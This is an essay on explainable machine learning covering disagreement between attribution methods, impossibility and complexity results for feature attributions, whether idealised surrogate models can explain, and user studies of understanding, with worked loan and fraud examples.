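Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists reported encountering such disagreements in their daily work. According to Sarpong and Commey, the same research compared six attribution methods on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

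A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. For example, suppose one method ranks four features A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, D, B. With $d_i$ for the difference between a feature's two ranks and $n$ for the number of features, the correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(0+4+1+1)}{4 \times 15} = 0.4$$

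The methods agree about the most important feature, but the runner-up on one list comes last on the other.

Disagreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is wrong, since their maps may need to be read differently. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) write that explanations of a model's decision are almost never unique, and trace the differences to assumptions about what an explanation is. Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network, starts from the definition of an explanation as a set of scores that add up to roughly the output. Its inventors supported it mainly by showing that the pictures looked right. Integrated Gradients can explain an input only in relation to a reference point. Mattioli and colleagues warn that judging one method by another's assumptions may be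 meaningless.

Post-hoc methods may describe a model correctly, but that is little help to a doctor who has two conflicting heat maps of the same scan. She wants to know something definite, such as whether the model would still report a tumour if a hospital's watermark were missing from the image. It is fair to ask of any method whether its scores would help her find out.

### What nobody can infer from complete and linear scores

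Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large family of methods the answer is, in general, no. Their theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

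where $\mu$ is the baseline, either a single input or a whole distribution such as the training data. A method is *linear* in their sense if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the entire model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

For example, suppose two lenders each base a credit score on income alone, with income scaled so that the baseline is 0 and an applicant's income is 1. The first lender's score rises from 0 to 0.4 as income goes from 0 to 0.8, and then rises by 0.1 for every further 0.1 of income. The second lender's score rises from 0 to 0.8 over the same range, and then *falls* by 0.1 for every further 0.1. Both give the applicant 0.6. Since income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to be $0.6 - 0 = 0.6$ for both lenders. If her income rises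 by a fifth, her score rises to 0.8 with the first lender and drops to 0.4 with the second, and she could not have predicted either change from the attribution.

The main theorem generalises this. Choose any two ways the output might respond to small or moderate changes in one feature, such as rising and falling. A user looks only at the attribution and guesses which of the two the model does, perhaps with the help of a coin. Let *specificity* be her chance of being right about the least favourable model of the first kind, and *sensitivity* her chance of being right about the least favourable model of the second kind. Then

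$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The proof constructs one model of each kind with exactly the same attribution. If the user answers "falling" with probability $h$ when she sees that attribution, she does so for both models, so she is right about one with probability $h$ and about the other with probability $1-h$. These probabilities add up to 1, the same total she would get by tossing a coin and being right about each model half the time.

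The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and that the baseline puts some weight outside the small range of changes the user cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues add that the proof would also work for features with more than a few separate values. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions made of a few straight pieces, like those of the two lenders. Neural networks of reasonable size easily meet this condition.

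A user can still learn a lot about how a model responds. If she knows that the model is linear, the scores show her how it responds. A plain gradient, which is not complete, reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently tiny change. In the lending example, the gradients at the applicant's income are $+1$ and $-1$, so they would have shown her that the output was sensitive to income. The simplest method is to query the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random queries are needed to detect whether a model responds by more than 1% to a 5% change in its inputs, assuming that its output can't change faster than its inputs do. By their formula, five queries give a better than 90% chance of detecting a response to a single pixel. For ten pixels that can all change together, such as those of a watermark on an X-ray, the same chance requires about 20,000 queries.

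The theorem also concerns the worst case, and the user may be facing an ordinary trained network rather than one built to fool her. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables (one on credit approval) and three of images. They moved single features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range and checked whether the attributions could predict which direction would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

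The results for tabular data are more damaging than those for images, because people do read a positive bar for income as advice to earn more. Few people want to know what would happen if one pixel became slightly brighter. The image experiments therefore don't show that a heat map fails to pick out the right region.

The two lenders' functions have only two linear pieces each, and the theorem's proof needs hardly more. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) nevertheless dismisses the theorem as unsurprising, arguing that nobody should expect simple scores to capture a function with many pieces. The paper does add an impossibility result of its own, which shows that ordinary attributions fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scoring whole groups of features avoids the failure.

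Bilodeau and colleagues show that scores satisfying completeness and linearity, such as those from SHAP and Integrated Gradients, don't settle the questions people use them to answer. Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both properties without contradiction.

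### The cost of a guaranteed answer

If scores can't settle such questions, perhaps a program could compute guaranteed answers. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study how hard this is for models with yes-or-no features. They work with *sufficient reasons*, which are sets of features that guarantee the output as long as their values stay fixed, whatever values the other features take. Under the "and" rule, the only sufficient reason for the applicant's approval is her high income together with her clean record.

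Checking a sufficient reason by brute force means running the model on every combination of values for the remaining features. With 100 binary features, three of them fixed, that takes $2^{97}$ runs, or about $1.6 \times 10^{29}$. For some kinds of model, there are faster methods. In the table, "easy" means that an algorithm exists whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the model. "Hard" means that no such algorithm works for every model of that kind unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false.

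| Question about one output | Decision tree | Single neuron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing this one feature alter the output? | easy | easy | easy |
| Do these features settle the output? | easy | easy | hard |
| Do some $k$ or fewer features settle the output? | hard | easy | harder still |
| In what share of cases does the output stay the same if these features are fixed? | easy | hard | hard |

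The table doesn't sort models neatly into readable and opaque ones. Finding a shortest sufficient reason is hard even for a decision tree, while a program can easily answer the first question, even for a neural network, by changing the feature and running the model again.

A decision may have more than one shortest reason. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions, and an applicant meets all 20. Any 10 of them are enough for approval, so she has 184,756 equally short reasons. An explanation that lists one of these reasons is true, but she might think those ten conditions mattered more than the others.

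By contrast, a model has exactly one smallest set of features that determines its output across all inputs. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for trees and networks, this set is easier to find than a shortest reason for a single case. But it contains every feature that affects the output for at least one input. For the loan model, it contains both features whether the rule uses "and" or "or", so the applicant doesn't learn much from it.

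These results cover only the worst case and one kind of explanation. Oh (2024) concedes too much in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* by reporting that explanations which are both interpretable and faithful are intractable for most non-trivial models. Bassan and colleagues don't show this, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and still be manageable for most of the networks people build. They also point out that existing verification software can handle some of these questions.

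Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask similar questions about the inside of a network. A *circuit* is a subset of the neurons, and a sufficient circuit is one that reproduces some behaviour of the network by itself. They prove that finding a smallest sufficient circuit is hard, even in shallow networks, and that many such problems don't even allow fast approximations with a guarantee. Some less demanding problems are feasible. For example, an efficient algorithm can find a sufficient circuit in which at least one neuron is indispensable, though others may be superfluous.

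So even when we can look inside the network, it is still hard to guarantee that an explanation is true. Explanations of large networks will therefore usually come without proof, like most claims in science, but this difficulty is no evidence that the explanations people actually produce are false.

### When methods agree

Scientists often trust a result more when several independent methods lead to it, and Schuster and Boge apply this idea to explanations. They propose two criteria. *Explanatory robustness* requires that different methods with the same goal give consistent explanations of the same output, and different explanations of different ones. *Explanation method robustness* applies to each method separately and comes first. With $z$ for an input together with its output, $X(z)$ for the explanation and $d'$ and $d$ for measures of distance, it requires that

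$$d'(z_i, z_j) < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(X(z_i), X(z_j)\bigr) < \delta, \qquad d'(z_i, z_j) > \varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(X(z_i), X(z_j)\bigr) > \delta'$$

Similar cases should get similar explanations, and clearly different cases should get different ones. How much difference counts depends on the context. Schuster and Boge apply the same requirement to whole models, and they regard the 2018 randomisation results as violations of its second half. In a study they also cite, several kinds of saliency map violated the first half by changing when the input was shifted by a constant, although the network's predictions stayed the same.

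The second half of the requirement is meant to catch methods that agree with each other but give different models the same explanation, and it works in the loan example. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree about the "and" rule, but the Shapley values are the same for the "or" rule, which treats half of all possible applicants differently. Applied strictly, though, the requirement would disqualify every complete and linear method, because Bilodeau and colleagues prove that each one gives the same score to some very different models. Schuster and Boge allow for a weaker version, in which different cases only have to get different explanations with high probability. A method's result then depends on which models the tester samples.

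Agreement is also weak evidence when the methods share their assumptions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a method is complete for a given baseline and gives zero to features that never affect the output, these two properties determine its scores for any model that uses a single feature. All such methods would therefore give income a score of 0.6 with both lenders, and their agreement wouldn't tell a user whether a raise would help her. Agreement between a LIME chart and a Shapley chart is better evidence than agreement between two complete methods, because LIME and Shapley are less likely to go wrong in the same way.

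Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency doesn't ensure correctness, and that nobody yet knows how closely the two are correlated. Tasks with planted cues, like the espresso and the baboon, would be a good way to find out.

### False, vague or unreliable?

A defender of these methods can reply that an attribution is true as a statement about the quantity its method defines. A correctly computed Shapley value is the average that the formula describes, and Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them. On this view, a user who takes the value for a forecast of what would happen after a raise has misread a true statement.

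This reply answers the general charge that post-hoc methods produce claims that aren't true of the model, which Páez makes, but there are exceptions. If a bank presents a surrogate as its actual rule, that claim is false wherever the two differ, whether or not a false simplification can still explain. Many published scores are also only estimates. For tabular data, for example, Bilodeau and colleagues approximated SHAP from 500 sampled subsets of features. The reply also does little to defend Guided Backpropagation. Its map accurately records a calculation that discards negative values, but nobody has said what fact about the network that calculation is supposed to measure.

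Vagueness is a more common fault, and it causes much of the ground-truth problem. A claim like "this pixel mattered most" is uncheckable until someone defines "mattered". Anyone with access to the model can check what-if claims directly, though, so Schuster and Boge are too pessimistic about these when they write that consistency is in general the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy.

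The experiments most directly support the charge that these methods are unreliable. People use attributions to draw conclusions about how a model would behave, and conclusions drawn from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often little better than guesses. Someone who controls a model can also deliberately make its attributions misleading. Gradients and LIME did better on some tables, so the charge holds for particular methods and questions. Users can't know whether a method will work on their own question without testing it.

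Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from medicine. A study of cancer trials used Shapley values to work out which eligibility criteria mattered, and it took values close to zero to mark criteria that had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how much a treatment improves survival. A criterion is either applied or dropped, so the theorem about continuous features doesn't cover this case, but the inference is still unsafe. Suppose that dropping either of two criteria changes the hazard ratio by an amount $c$, and that dropping both brings it back to where it started. The Shapley value of each criterion is then

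$$\tfrac{1}{2}(c - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - c) = 0$$

The zeros are exact, yet a trial that dropped just one of the criteria would get a different result.

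## Can a false simplification still explain?

A surrogate that gets some of a model's outputs wrong seems to fail the truth requirement. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that designers in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. One of her reasons is that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", a phrase Sullivan (2024) quotes in *SIDEs*. An explanation that matched the model completely would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original. So any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere.

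This is correct for a surrogate that gives an output for every input. If it isn't the same function as the model, the two differ on at least one input. But many explanations cover only some inputs. "The bank refuses everyone with a past default" is true under the "and" rule, which requires both a high income and a clean record. It could not replace the bank's model, because it leaves open what happens to applicants with a clean record. It is incomplete but true, as is a correct counterfactual about one applicant. LIME's linear surrogates are harder to classify because they give a number for every input but are designed to be accurate only near the case being explained. Whether such a surrogate is false therefore depends on which inputs the user takes it to cover.

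Rudin's argument therefore covers surrogates for whole models, but not all post-hoc explanations. Her practical advice is sound wherever a readable model works as well as an opaque one. Räz accepts it on that condition, and cites results suggesting that readable models can match opaque ones on tabular data. He adds that a less accurate readable model loses a different kind of truth, because it is worse at capturing the facts it was built to predict. Many developers still expect opaque models to be more accurate for tasks such as image recognition and translation. For these tasks, the choice is often between a partly false surrogate and no account of the whole model.

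### The rationalization objection

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends surrogates that are partly false. He calls the complaint against them the "rationalization objection", because critics think these methods supply a plausible story in place of the model's real reasons. Boris Babic and colleagues, whom he quotes, call the benefit "fool's gold" and say that users are left with "ersatz understanding". Fleisher turns the complaint into an argument with three premises:

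1. A surrogate works differently from the model it is meant to explain.
2. It sometimes gives different outputs.
3. Anything with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

He grants the first two premises and attacks the third.

He takes his account of understanding mainly from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. A person understands why something happened if she grasps an explanation of it, which means that she accepts the explanation and can use the information in it. That information has to be about causal patterns, which are regularities in how one thing changes when somebody changes another. A causal pattern may hold only in some circumstances and have exceptions. For example, an applicant would understand her approval if she accepted that her income and her record both counted and could work out what losing either would do.

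Fleisher thinks this is sufficient for understanding but allows that there may be other routes to it. Páez thinks surrogates give understanding but not explanations. Fleisher counts surrogates as explanations too, because he thinks an explanation can contain falsehoods and still carry information about a causal pattern.

### Gases and vampire bats

Scientists use false models all the time. An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood in a scientific model that helps it represent what matters. The standard example is the ideal gas law,

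$$PV = nRT$$

which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount $n$ of gas, with $R$ a constant. Physicists derive it by assuming that the molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but at low pressure and high temperature the law is very nearly right.

Physicists can also show why the falsehood does so little harm. A more accurate equation adds a series of corrections:

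$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B\,\frac{n}{V} + C\left(\frac{n}{V}\right)^2 + \dots$$

The coefficients $B$ and $C$ depend on the temperature and on how that gas's molecules interact. When the gas is thin, $n/V$ is small and the corrections almost vanish. Michael Strevens holds that a good idealisation distorts only factors that make no difference to what we want to explain. The ideal gas law meets his standard for thin gases, and it has the advantage of showing that the interactions don't matter there.

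Potochnik allows much bolder falsehoods. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that has not. To explain how this habit could evolve, biologists use a game in which two players meet repeatedly and each does better in the long run by returning favours. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Unlike the forces between molecules in a thin gas, population size and sexual reproduction do affect how traits spread. The modellers omit them to make the benefit of returning favours easier to see.

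Catherine Elgin, from whom Páez takes the phrase "true enough", calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". Jonathan Kvanvig is stricter and says that idealised models give understanding only "in an honorific sense".

Fleisher argues that LIME's surrogates have three benefits that are also signs of a scientific idealisation. They are simple enough to work through with pen and paper. They also show what is unimportant. LIME greys out parts of a photograph, which amounts to setting their influence to zero, much as the gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero. Finally, they focus on one pattern of interest, the effect of small changes to the input, because those are the changes an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

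The comparison is weakest on flagging. Fleisher himself says flagging works because any competent user immediately sees that the zero can't be literally true. A physicist knows that molecules attract one another, but someone looking at a greyed-out patch has no such knowledge of the network and will probably take the zero as a finding.

A linear surrogate can also be badly wrong about which inputs matter. Suppose a fraud model rejects an application whenever exactly one of two documents, a payslip and a bank statement, shows a London address. If 1 stands for a London address on a document and for a rejection in the output, the model outputs 1 for $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and 0 for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The linear surrogate that best fits these four cases is the constant $\tfrac{1}{2}$, with a weight of zero for both documents. A chart of its weights would show both as irrelevant, although moving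 either address into or out of London always reverses the decision.

So Fleisher refutes the third premise as a general claim, since the bat model works differently from real bats and gets some things wrong, yet still helps biologists understand them. The three signs don't settle whether a given surrogate is like the bat model. The fraud surrogate has all three, since it is simple, sets influences to zero and leaves a great deal out. But Fleisher says a model must also predict well before these signs count in its favour, and the fraud surrogate does not. He concedes that successful uses may be rare at present, because different methods often disagree and some can be manipulated.

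### What the loan surrogate gets right

For the loan model with the "and" rule, the best-fitting line over the four possible applicants is $g = -\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$, where $x_1 = 1$ for a high income and $x_2 = 1$ for a clean record.

| Applicant | Model's output | Surrogate's score | Decision if a score above ½ means approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, clean record | 1 | ¾ | approve |
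| High income, past default | 0 | ¼ | refuse |
| Low income, clean record | 0 | ¼ | refuse |
| Low income, past default | 0 | −¼ | refuse |

Every score is off by a quarter, yet with a cut-off of one half every decision is right. The cut-off matters more than it might seem to, because

$$-\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$$

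and this is the rule followed by the single artificial neuron that can implement the bank's model. With its cut-off, the surrogate has become the original, which is what Rudin would predict of a perfectly faithful explanation. If the bank's computer looks the answer up in a list of four entries instead, the surrogate is still right about every decision but wrong about how the computer reaches it.

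Whether the line is true enough depends on what someone wants to know. The approved applicant may ask if a single default would have cost her the loan. A default would have lowered her score from ¾ to ¼, below the cut-off, so the line gives her the right answer. An auditor may ask whether a high income ever counts against anyone. The weight on income is positive, so the line correctly implies that it never does.

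The line is not true enough for an applicant who wants to know how safe her approval was. The model approves every applicant like her, but her score of ¾ looks like a 75% chance of approval. A reader who saw the score of −¼ in the last row would know that the scores can't be probabilities, but the applicant sees only her own.

It is also wrong about how much income matters. It gives income a weight of one half whatever the applicant's record, but in the model a high income raises the output by 1 for someone with a clean record and by 0 for someone with a default. That dependence makes the rule an "and" rule. For the "or" rule, which requires only one of the two advantages, the best-fitting line is $+\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$. The lines for the two rules have the same weights and differ only in the constant, so a bar chart of the weights looks the same for both.

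Even a surrogate that gets every decision right may have misleading weights. The rule "approve if $0.9x_1 + 0.6x_2$ is greater than 1" also matches the bank's model for all four applicants. The rule's chart would make income look more important than the past record, but the bank's model treats the two alike.

In his 2024 paper on toy surrogates, Páez denies that surrogates are either Galilean or Aristotelian idealisations. Galilean idealisations are temporary distortions that scientists hope to remove as their methods improve. Páez argues that a surrogate could never go through that process, because once fully corrected it would be the model it was meant to explain. Aristotelian idealisations, such as those Strevens describes, keep only the causes that made the difference. Páez objects that many equally accurate surrogates use different features and weights, and that there is no known ground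 truth to choose between them.

He is right that the weights vary, but the bank's model gives a definite output for each applicant, and anyone with access can look it up. These outputs are a ground truth that accurate surrogates have to agree on. A user can therefore rely on what an accurate surrogate implies about decisions while ignoring its exact weights.

### Ptolemy's circles

Juan Durán thinks that typical surrogates resemble a discredited theory more than the ideal gas law. Knoks and Raleigh report that he compares them to Ptolemy's account of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. Ptolemy put the earth at the centre and had each planet travel around a small circle, which itself moved around a larger one. This reproduces the backward loops, but we actually see them because we are watching from a moving earth. For Durán, "explanation" is a success term, so a model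 that predicts the right positions for the wrong reason doesn't explain them. If Páez's orrery, the mechanical model that helps people understand these loops, had followed Ptolemy's design, visitors would have seen the same motion and learned a false reason for it.

Ptolemy's system and the ideal gas law are both false, so falsehood alone can't be what separates them. Durán's positive demand is a better criterion. He wants a formal connection between the surrogate and the model, and complains that nobody spells one out. Ptolemy's system shows why such a connection matters. For the outer planets, the small circle reproduces the effect of the earth's own orbit. An astronomer who knows this can use Ptolemy's diagram to work out the real cause of the planets' apparent loops, but someone who takes the circle for a path in space will be misled by it.

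The loan surrogate has such a connection, because for all four possible applicants its score is above one half exactly when the model outputs 1. That is a true proposition about the model, even though every score is false. Because it connects only their outputs, it supports claims about what the bank would decide but not about how its computer works. Knoks and Raleigh add that the connection has to be specific, because it is easy to find many similarities between a surrogate and a network. A designer can't create this connection just by intending the surrogate to represent the network. Páez appeals to the designer's intention but admits that it determines only which of the two represents the other.

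In *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (2021), Durán also objects that people have long mistaken classifications for explanations. This is a fair warning about surrogates. If a bank tells an applicant that a second, simpler model would also have approved her, it hasn't explained either approval. The reason has to come from the simpler model's rule, which can supply it only if the rule has a known connection to the first model.

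Knoks and Raleigh themselves worry that nobody knows a neural network well enough to tell what a surrogate leaves out. Fleisher replies that scientists also know bat evolution and subatomic particles only through models. They trust these models because the models predict well and have other virtues, and he thinks surrogates should face the same tests.

The history of Boyle's law gives him some support. The law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, dates from the 1660s. Physicists took about two centuries to explain in terms of molecules why real gases depart from it, but they could measure the departures in the meantime. A bank's engineers are better placed than those physicists because they can run their model on any input, including invented applicants.

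His reply is less convincing when there are many features. The gas law's errors grow predictably as the pressure rises, so a few measurements show where to stop using it, but a surrogate with hundreds of features may have errors scattered among combinations that nobody has thought to test. A customer can't run these tests, so the objection still holds for her unless somebody tells her what the engineers found.

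### Telling idealisation from deception

Falsehoods in a model can do damage. Sullivan gives the example of a 2021 model of nitrogen pollution by RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computation, the model treated deposits from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while those from farms spread much further. It therefore attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms, and the distortion later had to be removed. Since the ideal gas law is also false, Sullivan concludes that critics should ask which falsehoods are acceptable, and she proposes a procedure for deciding.

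The evaluator first asks what the explanation is for, then which scientific practice of idealisation it follows and what justifies that practice. Next she identifies the values behind the practice and turns them into rules that an experiment can test. Finally she checks what users take the explanation to mean. A method can fail at any stage, or because the stages don't fit together.

For illustration, Sullivan adopts Strevens's standard that only factors that make no difference may be distorted, and derives three possible rules from it. With $f$ for the opaque model, $g$ for the surrogate, $X$ for the features of an input and $I_g$ for the features that $g$ treats as irrelevant, they are:

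- *Map*: $g(x) = f(x)$ for every input $x$.
- *Elimination*: $f(X \setminus Y) = f(X)$ for every set $Y$ of features in $I_g$. Removing features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant must leave the model's decision unchanged.
- *Prob*: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

The loan surrogate fails the map rule on scores but passes it on decisions. The fraud surrogate also fails the elimination rule, because it treats both addresses as irrelevant even though changing either one reverses the decision.

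Both rules are needed in practice, since nobody can test a large model on every input. Suppose a lender's model uses income, and a surrogate uses postcode, which happens to match income for everyone in the test data, so the two agree about every applicant tested. The elimination rule exposes the mistake, because the surrogate treats income as irrelevant, but the model's decision changes when an applicant's income changes and her postcode stays the same.

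Elimination also has drawbacks. A program has to replace a removed feature with something, which causes the same problem as the grey patches in deletion tests on images. The number of sets to try also doubles with each additional irrelevant feature, so for a large model an engineer would have to test only a sample of them, which means using a version of the prob rule.

Sullivan judges that LIME and SHAP are at serious risk of failing, partly because they agree too little with opaque models. She makes clear that this verdict depends on Strevens's standard. The bat model would fail that standard too, because it distorts things that do make a difference. Someone who prefers Potochnik's view could defend a surrogate that ignores real influences, but would have to name the pattern it isolates and show that the opaque model has it. For the loan surrogate, one such pattern is that neither advantage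 ever counts against an applicant.

Sullivan also considers using several imperfect methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond for different purposes. She warns that nobody has a rule for combining LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals when they conflict, and that several explanations at once may overload users. She thinks the approach may be useful only to engineers who audit models.

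Sullivan's clearest case of deception involves no false statement. A counterfactual method has to select a few counterfactuals out of many, even if, as its defenders say, its outputs can't be false because they come from the model itself. If its purpose is to give people advice they can follow, it will leave out anything they can't change. Suppose a model refuses someone a loan mainly because of her race, and the lender tells her, correctly, that paying off some debt would have got her the loan. This may be fine as advice, but it hides the main reason if the lender presents it as the explanation of the refusal. Sullivan therefore accepts the omission only if the lender makes clear that it is offering advice, not explaining the refusal.

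An explanation can mislead people even if nobody intends it to. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) attributes misleading explanations to the interaction of technical limits, users' biases and organisations' priorities, as well as to malice. A bar chart that omits its constant term could mislead an applicant even if everyone at the bank were honest.

### What a surrogate should come with

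Räz sets a minimum requirement: people who use idealisations should label them. He also points out that labels tend to get lost as others pass the explanation on. For a surrogate, "this is a simplification" is too vague to be much use, because it gives the reader no idea which conclusions are safe. A useful label would state:

- which inputs the designers fitted and tested the surrogate on;
- whether it is meant to match the model's scores or only its decisions, and how often it does so for people like the reader;
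- whether it agrees with the model about the reader's own case;
- what happened to the model's output when somebody changed the features that the surrogate leaves out;
- which questions it can't answer, such as how the effect of one feature depends on another.

For the loan surrogate, the label could read: "Tested on all four kinds of applicant. A score above one half always means approval. The score is not a probability, and the weights do not show that each advantage is useless without the other." That is already more than most applicants would want to read. Räz describes the general problem that a simplified account misleads people if it hides how it departs from the full story, but overloads them if it lists every departure. He suggests that an expert could guide each person through the differences that matter to them, which would work better than a standard text but cost much more.

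*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which uses fake-review detection as its example, describes a similar dilemma between faithful explanations that nobody can use and friendly stories only loosely connected to the model. The loan applicant does not face this dilemma, because "you would have been refused with a low income or with a past default" is shorter than the label, easy to follow and entirely true. A bank that can find a true partial statement like this does not need a false simplification.

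Surrogates are more useful to people who want an overview of a model too complicated to describe accurately in a few lines. They can tolerate some errors if they know roughly how common the errors are and where they occur. But a surrogate that would have approved an applicant can't explain why the model refused her, however closely it matches the model on everyone else, just as the ideal gas law can't explain a measurement at a pressure where it fails. A bank can check for this by running both the model and the surrogate on her application before it sends the refusal letter.

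## Do people understand a model better after seeing these outputs?

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, treat an explanation as an act of communication, which is good to the extent that it enables its audience to draw the inferences that some purpose requires. Its quality can therefore be judged only for a particular audience and purpose. If a bank sent an applicant a true and carefully labelled explanation and she learned nothing from it, they would count that as a failure to explain.

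One of their examples is a man called Mo who says he understands his fridge. While the fridge works, he means that he can use it to keep food fresh. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there, because she could repair it. Mo knows as much as before, but he now needs to draw different inferences. Similarly, an applicant can learn from the Shapley values in the loan example which features counted, but not what effect a single default would have had.

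This is close to Páez's account of understanding as successful use, except that Nyrup and Robinson keep the word "explanation" for whatever produces the understanding. Their pragmatist view makes experiments with users much more important, because it implies that a method has not explained the model to its users if they get no better at the inferences they need. On the traditional view, such experiments can only show whether people grasp an explanation.

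This view may seem to confuse explaining with persuading. If an explanation succeeds through its effect on the audience, a soothing letter that convinces a refused applicant that the bank is fair might seem a good one. Nyrup and Robinson reply that people can use explanations to mislead or to win trust, but that these uses depend on the normal one, just as lying depends on a general expectation that people tell the truth. A letter that only reassures the applicant doesn't help her work out anything about the model.

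Nyrup and Robinson also discuss a harder case. An AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, want only a coherent story about the illness. Nyrup and Robinson accept that an astrological story would be a good explanation in this context. But they add that people rarely need only a coherent story, and that giving a family nothing else would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative. The dispute is then about which purposes matter, which is an ethical question.

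This reply covers most of what people want from explanations of opaque models. An applicant contesting a refusal and an engineer looking for a fault both need to draw correct inferences about the model, and a researcher can check those inferences by running it. The worry remains if a company chooses a purpose that false beliefs would serve just as well.

### Ways to test understanding

Researchers test people's understanding of a model by giving them tasks. In *forward simulation*, a participant predicts the model's output for a new case. In *counterfactual simulation*, she changes a feature of the case to change the output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses both tasks, following work by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. For the loan model that requires both a high income and a clean record, a participant would pass if she predicted that the model would refuse someone with a high income and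 a past default, and then removed the default to get an approval.

Other researchers ask participants to name the factor that decided a case, or to find a fault. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) asks participants to identify where a model makes systematic errors. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) asks them to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. All three make the same decisions on the five images shown, so participants can judge accuracy only from the explanations. However, the researchers chose images for which the more accurate classifiers had produced more reasonable explanations. Participants can therefore score well by recognising sensible heat maps, and the test doesn't measure whether they could spot a poor classifier whose heat maps look sensible.

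A participant who is shown a surrogate may learn to predict the surrogate rather than the model. If a decision tree agrees with a network in 90% of cases, someone who follows the tree perfectly will be wrong about the network in the other 10%. An experiment that scores participants against the tree's predictions measures only how readable the tree is.

All these tasks differ from asking people whether they feel they understand. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review which found that much of the literature evaluates explanations through questionnaires and interviews about user satisfaction. Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect, but they are poor evidence of understanding unless people who give high ratings also succeed at the tasks.

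### Cats, horses and insulin

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran one of the first experiments of this kind on a deep image network. Their 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether the network would detect a cat in seven photographs and a horse in another seven. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar ones along with the network's outputs. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12 examples, made with Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation. This group predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, against 55.1% for the group without maps (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14.

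Both scores are low. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs (six correct detections and four false alarms), so a participant who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants weren't told this, but the network had also reported the animal in nine of every 12 examples. They seem to have expected the network to be right, predicting a correct verdict 67.3% of the time when only 42.9% of the verdicts were correct. On the network's mistakes, even participants with maps did worse than chance, although Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't allow firm conclusions about particular kinds of mistake.

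The maps did change what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to, 83.9% of the answers from the group with maps were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% from the group without maps. But someone can know that the network responds to legs and still be unable to predict whether it will find a horse standing behind a fence. A saliency map doesn't show how much the score would fall if the legs were hidden. It also can't highlight the brightness or contrast of the whole photograph, which may matter just as much.

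van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, found a similar gap with explanations in words. They asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and were using a system that advised them on insulin doses. The system was fictitious and followed simple rules about things like exercise, sleep and temperature. One group read rule-based explanations, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. A second group read about two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had been correct and one in which different advice had been. The third group got no explanations.

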